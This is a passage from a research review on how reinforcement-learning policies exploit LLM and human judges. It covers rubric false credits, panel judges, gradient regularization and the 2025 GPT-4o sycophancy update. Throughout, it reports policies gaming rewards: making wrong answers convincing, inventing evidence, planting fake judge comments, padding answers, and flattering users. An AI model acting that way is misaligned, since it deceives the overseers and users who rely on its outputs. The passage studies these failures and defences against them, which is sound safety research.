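Here FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the share of correct answers the judge rejects. With an accuracy of 0.20, an FPR of 0.91 and an FNR of 0.035, the gap comes to about 0.72. It can never exceed $1-a$, so a policy that is usually right has little to gain from fooling the judge. When the same model could reason at length and got 84% of a related set of problems right, the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the policy usually fails, as it was in *Which Loopholes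 Get Found?*

Zhou then showed the policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

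The policy had trained against only one of these judges, but its wrong answers became more convincing to all of them. Even the strict panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three runs, and 55% in the mildest run.

Zhou attributes the panel's failure to a blind spot that the judges share, but the high error rate of each judge seems to matter more. Each accepts more than half of the wrong answers on its own. If their errors were independent, the panel would still accept 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of wrong answers. Overlapping errors account for the other eight points of the panel's actual rate. The judges' error rates did move in the same direction, since training against one judge raised all three.

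Using the panel as the training reward didn't prevent exploitation. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Weighting judges and dropping disagreements

A panel can also produce a combined score. *Judging the Judges* tried this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical questions and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. The choice of judge mattered a good deal even when only one was used. Five judges, each used alone with the same rubrics, produced policies that scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training.

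A plain average did no better than the stronger of its two judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone led to a score of 0.296 and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone to 0.338, and averaging their ratings gave 0.307. The researchers then made two changes. They weighted each judge's expected rating by its confidence,

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\text{Var}}$$

where Var is the variance of the judge's probabilities over the marks from 1 to 5. A judge that is certain of a 4 has a weight of 1. A judge split equally between 1 and 5 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of only 0.2. The combined rating is about 3.8, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

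The second change removes disputed outputs. If the two judges differ by more than a set share of the scale (1.2 points in the medical runs), the software replaces the output's reward with the average reward of the undisputed outputs in its group, so the output's advantage is zero.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini as the judges, both changes together scored 0.364, against 0.338 and 0.339 for the judges used separately. Confidence weighting without the filter scored only 0.330. One of the paper's examples, from an extra run with a newer DeepSeek model, shows why weighting isn't enough. The question was whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to oppose overriding her, but the answer defended doing so. DeepSeek's expected rating was 1.96. GPT-4o mini's was 4.99, which means it put almost all its probability on a 5, so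 confidence weighting would favour the judge that was wrong. In four such runs, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the disputed cases, which suggests that the filter mainly discards outputs that a lenient judge has overrated.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a test with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, the policy scored 0.314 without a filter and 0.330 with the best threshold. A slightly looser threshold, which removed only 2% of outputs, gave 0.273. Removing so few outputs seems unlikely to lower the score that much, so separate training runs may well differ by several points by chance. The paper's confidence intervals for HealthBench don't cover this variation. On GPQA Diamond, where the researchers did train each policy five times, the panel's lead over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) wasn't statistically significant.

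GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the researchers had another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade them. The policy trained with the panel dropped by less than a point and stayed in first place. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini alone dropped from 33.9 to 30.8, as one would expect if it had partly learned what that particular judge scores highly.

Length was the clearest sign of exploitation in these runs. In a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, 4% of the untrained model's answers reached the limit. After training, the share was 97% with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 76% with DeepSeek, 43% with GPT-4o mini and 16% with Gemini. A simple length penalty reduced the GPT-4o mini figure to 0.2% without lowering the policy's score, and it costs much less than adding a second judge.

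None of these runs lasted longer than about 100 steps. The filter works only when the judges disagree, so it doesn't catch wrong answers that persuade both of them, as many did in Zhou's experiment. It can also discard a case in which only one judge has spotted a real danger, a risk that *Judging the Judges* acknowledges.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou got a far larger improvement by changing the order in which a single judge worked. When told to solve the problem again and reject anything doubtful, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The judge was the same model in both cases and could see the policy's answer each time.

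The likely reason is that a plausible answer pulls the judge towards it. A judge that really works alone accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which gives a simple limit:

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it couldn't see the policy's answer, so a judge working independently should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The judge accepted 71.9%, about ten times that limit, which means it can't have been solving the problems independently, even if its instructions told it to.

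The 1.2% comes from an audit of 128 questions. On the full test set of 1,319, Zhou hid the policy's answer from the judge completely, and the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When used as a training reward, this procedure accepted no wrong answers in any of three runs on the smaller set. The new reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

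The experiment was a very favourable case because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, hampered by its answer format, solved about 20%. But developers often want a policy that becomes better than its judge. Zhou's results on programming problems cover this case. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and various judges chose among them. The table gives the gap between how often each judge passed its chosen program and how often that program passed the tests.

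| Judge | Ordinary judging | Writing its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |

The larger judge improved, though it was still far too generous. The smaller one got worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

In effect, the judge writes its own reference answer. That explains why the method works well when the judge is competent, and it fits the early finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had a reference solution. It also explains why the method doesn't carry over easily to open-ended work. Two good answers about ibuprofen and warfarin might not share a single sentence, so a mismatch with the judge's own answer doesn't show that the policy's answer is bad. Before reading the policy's answer, a judge could instead commit to a list of the warnings that any good answer needs, which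 amounts to writing a rubric. Zhou suggests this but leaves it for future work.

### Judges that gather evidence

A judge may score an agent's run wrongly because it can't see what happened. If a policy's task is to take two photos on a phone, the screenshots from its run may never show whether the phone saved them. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a way to find out. One model plans a check, such as opening the gallery to look for new photos, and a second agent carries it out on the phone after the policy has finished. The first model then compares the results of the check with the policy's run.

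On more than 3,000 runs, this judge was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record of a run. Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. In one set of tests, the judge accepted about 16% of failed runs when it had only the full record, about 7% with planned checks, and about 5% with repeated rounds of checking.

The method relies on tasks being easier to check than to do. On AndroidLab, a collection of phone tasks, one agent succeeded at 66% of the checks but only 28% of the tasks. The method should therefore be more useful than Zhou's procedure when the policy is stronger than the judge. It still needs a good planning model. When Dai and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4o, accuracy in one test fell from 93.1% to 85.0%. Each judgment costs about six cents, or roughly half a dollar for a GRPO group of eight.

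They used the judge to decide when an agent should try again, which raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. They left reinforcement learning for later work. The 93.7% has the same weakness as the agreement scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because it comes from agents that hadn't been trained to fool this judge. There is some reason for optimism, since a policy can't produce two photos with words alone, but it might learn to pass the check by copying two old photos.

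*SmartSnap* (2025) trains an agent by rewarding it for completing the task and for collecting a small set of snapshots that prove it to the judge. On AndroidLab, this raised the success rate and reduced the work needed for judging. But an agent that chooses its own evidence could learn to leave out whatever would count against it, which is harder when the judge does its own checking.

Evidence of effort is particularly easy to fake. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that checks for repeated attempts to fix a program and test it again. An agent could meet this criterion by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The paper adds programs that subtract a point for such empty repetition. These programs never add points, so the policy can't use them to earn extra reward.

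Hu and colleagues describe two more approaches in their survey. ZeroGUI queries the judge several times and counts a run as a success only if every verdict agrees. This removes only random errors. WebRL trains its reward model on the policy's own runs, so that the judge adapts as the policy's behavior changes. The survey still lists robustness under sustained training as an open problem.

### Limits on the policy's training

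A developer who can't improve the judge can restrict the policy instead. The traditional method is the drift penalty from the original version of GRPO, which reduces the reward in proportion to the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The rationale is that a judge is most reliable on outputs like those it has already seen.

The results are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the Llama policy exploited the judge at all four. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty could rescue a training run or hold it back, and they proposed an alternative.

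Their alternative starts from the idea that many exploits are brittle. If a strange arrangement of brackets earns full marks from a judge, a slightly different arrangement may earn nothing. True quality usually changes more gradually, so a steep change in reward between similar outputs is a sign that the judge has made a mistake. Gradient regularization steers training away from such places by penalizing the steepness itself:

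$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

$J$ is the average reward from the judge, $\phi$ is the policy's weights, and the gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how quickly the reward changes as the weights change. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the software calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and recalculates it. In one experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes more than seven seconds.

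The researchers tested both penalties on school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answers. The table shows the policies' true accuracy.

| Training | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule-based reward | 1.5B policy, rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
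| Drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost nearly all its maths ability, even though the judge had the answers. The smaller policy produced outputs full of surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The drift penalty prevented the larger policy's collapse, and gradient regularization did better, though neither matched training with the rule-based reward. The models were small, and the results for the larger policy come from single runs.

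The table also suggests why drift penalties work in some experiments and not in others. They should help when the exploit is further from the starting model than good answers are, as bizarre formatting probably is. They can't do much about ordinary arithmetic slips, such as those that judges accepted in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, because the starting model already made them. When the starting model is nearly always wrong, good answers are far from it too, which may be why the smaller policy did eight points worse with the penalty under the rule-based reward. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while Moonshot's Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

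A compromise is to reset the reference copy to the current policy periodically, so that the penalty limits sudden changes but not how far the policy can move overall. In a summarization test, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1% but barely changed that of a stronger model (82.5% and 82.0%).

The size of the gradient could also help developers detect exploitation. In the runs with a judge and no penalty, it rose as exploitation set in, and a developer can measure it without knowing any correct answers. The signal may not be reliable for every kind of exploit, however. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could be wrong across a broad, flat region, and that their method, gradient regularization, might then steer the policy into it, although they never saw this happen. A general preference for long or confident answers could easily be an error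 of that kind, since small changes to a confident answer leave it just as confident. The same could be true of the made-up rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which kept working when the prompt, the judge and the scoring method all changed.

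## Whether human graders do better

Liu and colleagues read samples of outputs and spotted the made-up rules that had fooled several language-model judges. Kenton and colleagues spotted their policy's fake judge comments in the same way. A person who reads a hundred outputs can notice that they all make the same excuse, which a judge can't do if it scores each output separately. But these readers were researchers who had plenty of time and were looking for problems. Paid graders who mark hundreds of answers work under different conditions, and psychologists have studied the resulting errors for more than a century.

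### Halo and severity

*A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (Thorndike, 1920) reports that when two large companies rated their employees, the scores for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all highly correlated, and to about the same degree. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each employee as generally good or generally inferior and let this feeling influence every score, which is known as the halo effect. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's intelligence scores had a correlation of 0.58 with leadership scores and 0.51 with physique scores.

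Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often do occur together. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on halo measures in applied research, partly because nobody had found a way to separate real correlations from illusory ones. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) explain in *Rating the Ratings* that it takes an experiment to show that a general impression changes a judgement the rater has enough information to make. For example, a researcher could give raters the same answer about warfarin with either a friendly or a curt opening, and check whether the score for the bleeding warning changes.

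A single overall score hides any halo effect, since there are no separate scores to compare.

Raters also differ in how strictly they mark. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored the same 148 submissions from teams doing creative work, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Their team scores correlated with each other at only 0.35 to 0.55, so they also disagreed about which work was better.

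GRPO cancels differences in severity between raters if one person scores the whole group. But if a strict rater scores two of four equally good outputs and a lenient rater scores the other two, the advantages are −0.87, −0.87, +0.87 and +0.87, however small the difference in severity, and the policy learns only from which rater scored each output.

### Marking the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) applied these ideas to language models. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main tests before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers each marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, three times. Marks on five competencies added up to a total out of 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays from the original ASAP collection, which already had marks from two trained people.

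The models' ENEM marks all correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the models differed greatly in severity. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest model averages differed by 15% to 33%. A wider gap is expected among eleven models than between two people, but a measure of spread that allows for this was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models.

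Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models rate social media comments for hatefulness. The models' ranking of the comments was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but they were less ready than people to agree that a comment was dehumanising or called for violence.

Sunkavalli also split the variation in the models' ENEM marks by source:

| Source of variation | Share |
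|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 56.7% |
| Some judges marking more strictly overall | 16.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| A judge changing its mark on a repeat | 7.8% |
| Differences between prompts | 3.5% |
| Judges marking particular prompts more strictly | 1.0% |

A judge's overall severity matters a great deal to a student who needs 600 points to pass. For GRPO, disagreements between judges about particular essays and random changes in a judge's marks matter more. Together they make up about 28% of the variation in a single judge's marks for essays on the same prompt, and the share would probably be higher in a GRPO group, where the outputs are more similar. No equivalent breakdown exists for people, since the ENEM collection doesn't identify its human raters.

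The models did no worse than people on halo. Sunkavalli estimated each essay's quality and each rater's severity, then measured whether a rater's remaining errors on different traits rose and fell together. The pre-registered comparison used different essays for models and people, and suggested more halo in the models (0.26 against 0.15). A later check on the same English essays and traits pointed the other way:

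| Essays | Halo in 11 models (median) | Halo in the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question open because the figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. The same human graders' halo ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the calculation left out the models. Asking about each competency in a separate request roughly halved the halo in a group of cheaper models, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

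On one of the four English sets, which consisted of long narratives, the best model agreed more closely with the first rater than a second trained rater did, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.62. On the other three sets, the second rater agreed more closely. Picking the best of eleven models after seeing the results also makes the models look somewhat better than they are.

### Strengths and weaknesses within an essay

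*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) examines whether graders can tell what is unusually weak or strong about an essay compared with the rest of it. The study used 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English, which 80 trained raters had marked on ten aspects. Only 12 of the raters marked consistently enough to pass the researchers' filter, and they supplied the reference scores.

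The researchers conclude that models are better at finding relative weaknesses and people at finding relative strengths. The averages only partly support this. GPT-4.1 beat a single human rater on weaknesses (33.7 against 31.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect), but the other two models didn't. Llama 3.1 also narrowly beat the human rater on strengths (35.6 against 34.6).

The human rater was better than all three models at spotting strengths in six of the ten aspects, including accuracy and fluency, but better at spotting weaknesses in only three. Two of those three were the writer's involvement and willingness to communicate, which are among the most subjective aspects. Two people's combined marks beat every model on average. People had an advantage in this test because each human rater's own marks helped to set the reference scores.

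### Changes between model versions

A developer can't assume that a judge will mark the same way after an update. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark changed in all five. The smallest change was 19 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the largest was 133, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Some updates made the judge stricter and others made it more lenient. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

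The updates seem to have changed the level of the marks more than the ranking. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the correlation with human marks went from 0.51 to 0.53, but weighted kappa dropped from 0.36 to 0.25. Weighted kappa falls when one rater is stricter than another. A developer who switched judges during a run would see the average reward drop by 13% of the scale and might think the policy had got worse. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time.

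People's standards can drift as well, but the audit had no repeated human marks with which to measure this.

### Training for human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a policy's wrong answers more convincing to people. One policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs.

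As in most such training, the rewards were substitutes for human approval. For the passage questions, the reward came from a model trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general preferences about chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

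The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the passage questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
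|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward from similar verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward from chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the change there isn't simply a result of the policy failing on different problems. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so they weren't being lazy. That policy wrote convoluted code that passed the evaluators' own tests, while the question-answering policies invented more convincing evidence.

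On the passage questions, evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They therefore had to rely heavily on the policy's argument.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the passage questions. It cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were never given the passages. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding right.

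Using the original setup and chatbot-preference reward, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They then restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that something else they had changed also mattered, although they attribute the original exploitation entirely to the missing text.

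In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers said that such cuts are common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check it. The second point is a reasonable argument for using a poorly informed judge, but not for training a policy that can't see the passage either.

People accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies, and the critique by Chandna and colleagues doesn't overturn that result, because they didn't rerun the human measurements. They do cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such policies.

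The programming result is better supported. The software had also cut about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two easy tests, not human feedback, so the result shows that a policy trained on easy tests can fool people who write easy tests, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

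### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a much larger example from a commercial model. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, completed on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

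OpenAI confirms that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. It believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the new reward, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

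The update looked good in automated evaluations before launch, though none of them specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it also liked it. But that trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so if training on ratings had made the model try to please people, the change would have looked like an improvement.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had spent a lot of time with it and knew how it was supposed to behave. The company launched the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give spot checks more weight, and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users.

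### Cost, questioning and repeated attempts

Wen and colleagues paid human graders $1.50 or $3 for each three-minute verdict. At those rates, the 1.2 million or so scores in the longest runs by Liu and colleagues would cost between $1.8 million and $3.7 million and take about 61,000 hours. Sunkavalli's audit made 110,571 requests to language models for about $460, or 0.4 cents each. At that rate, the same number of scores would cost about $5,000. A judge that reasons at length would cost more, since these models returned only brief scores.

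One possible advantage of human graders is that a developer can ask them to explain a verdict afterwards. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how reliable such explanations are. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice, but in 200 cases the page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Their explanations are therefore weak evidence of why they chose as they did. Their original choices may still have been sound, so the 91% is not an error rate for ordinary preference labels.

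Wu also falsely told fifteen language models that they had picked the other response. Nine almost never accepted this, although their task was easier because their earlier answers were still in their context. Under explicit social pressure, however, most models abandoned their real choices, at a median rate of 91.4%. A developer questioning a model judge should therefore avoid hinting at the expected answer. Changing one detail of the output and asking for a new score avoids this problem, but it is harder to do with a person who remembers the first version.

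In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the policy was trained. Training evidently exploited weaknesses that were common among the evaluators, despite the differences between them.

The policy also gets far fewer attempts at exploiting human graders. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a pattern needed at least 234 rewards before it counted as exploited, and someone who spot-checks a few hundred outputs is unlikely to reward one pattern that often. This protection weakens once a developer trains a reward model on people's verdicts, because that model can score any number of attempts and imitates people's preferences, including their mistakes. Wen and colleagues' policies misled evaluators who had never rewarded them.

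## Whether separate criteria prevent exploitation

A policy that only has to make a good general impression can often do so by writing long, confident answers. Separate criteria might make exploitation harder, because the policy has to satisfy each specific requirement. Fan and colleagues describe rubric rewards as less prone to overoptimization than reward models that give one overall score. But in several experiments from 2026, policies exploited rubric rewards too, in two ways.

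Sometimes the judge gives false credit, marking a criterion as met when it isn't. For example, if a criterion requires an answer about warfarin to warn about bleeding, a lenient judge might accept advice to be careful when combining medicines.

At other times the judge makes no mistake, but the rubric has a gap. Suppose an answer warns about bleeding, sends the patient to a pharmacist and uses plain language, then adds two pages about diet and exercise, some of it wrong. It meets all three criteria, though three sentences would serve most patients better. A more accurate judge would prevent false credits but wouldn't close the gap.

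### Counting false credits

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rubrics from the public RubricHub collection. In each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) and another with a strong judge (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference judge and took no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

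Every 25 steps, each policy answered 300 test prompts. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge accepted now but hadn't accepted 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits that criterion, and $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If an answer gains credit for the bleeding warning (weight 1.0) and for plain language (weight 0.3), and the panel rejects only the warning, the rate is 1.0/1.3, or about 77%.

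| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge, medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising rate of false credits doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge. Suppose 25 steps of training bring 15 genuine credits and 10 false ones, for a rate of 40%. If the policy later runs out of easy improvements and gains only 5 genuine credits and another 10 false ones, the rate rises to 67%. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Mahmoud and colleagues report that further training produced more false credits of the same kinds. Most of the weak judge's new credits late in training were still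 false by the panel's standard.

The damage was moderate. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. However, HealthBench can miss harm that its criteria don't cover.

The panel can itself be wrong. The researchers compared each model's verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria, using a measure where 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the strong training judge scored 80.2. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, it is far from clear that the panel is right, so some of the 15% to 21% may be ordinary disagreement rather than exploitation. The weak judge scored lower, at 76.3, and its exploitation rate climbed during training,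 so the evidence that it was exploited is stronger.

Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion also protects less than it seems to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges from different companies on nine collections of outputs with human verdicts. On all seven collections with graded criteria, such as a rating from 1 to 5, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. When a small classifier-like judge called Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement among three companies' models therefore shouldn't be counted as three independent opinions, although Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used different models and gave yes-or-no verdicts.

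### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe how the training judge had failed in each of the 53,447 false credits from the four runs. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. Nearly all of them fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Accepting part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for a warning about bleeding and an explanation of the cause, but the answer gives only the warning.
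- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer tells the patient to ask a pharmacist first, and the judge infers a warning that the answer never gives.
- **Matching the topic instead of the claim (29.4%).** The answer discusses the side effects of blood thinners but never connects them with ibuprofen.

The mix of errors barely changed between judges, subjects or stages of training, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. None of these errors requires a strange output like the fake judge comments in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, so someone reading samples could easily overlook them.

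The judge's instructions already said to mark a criterion as unmet unless the answer met every part of it, so repeating this more firmly may not help much. Splitting compound criteria into single ones might help, though the researchers didn't test this, and it wouldn't fix the other two errors.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder kind of false credit, in which a rubric judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. The judge often gave full marks to every answer to a prompt, so the rubric score gave GRPO nothing to learn from. The paper's stricter judge must quote supporting text for each criterion about content. Regrading the answers without credit for claims of correctness lowered their scores.

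### A stopping signal from the policy

Measuring the exploitation rate takes three expensive models. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

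$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the policy's probabilities, $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric and $y$ is an answer written with access to the rubric. The logarithms are averaged over tokens. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The closer $\Delta$ is to zero, the more the policy writes without the rubric as though it had seen it.

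The comparison works because the policy follows a rubric much better when it can see it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored answers written with the rubric in view between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while answers written without it never scored above 0.38. Training against an accurate judge should make answers written without the rubric more like those written with it, but training on false credits eventually moves them in a different direction.

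In all four runs, the signal followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or just before the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak judge, stopping at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

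This helps with the problem in the debate experiment, where the developer couldn't tell when quality had started to fall. But the signal measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric. If following the rubric makes answers worse, the signal will still improve. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, and the answers got worse by another standard.

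### Better rubric scores, worse answers

For that run, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7, and did the same for answers to HealthBench prompts.

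| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone.

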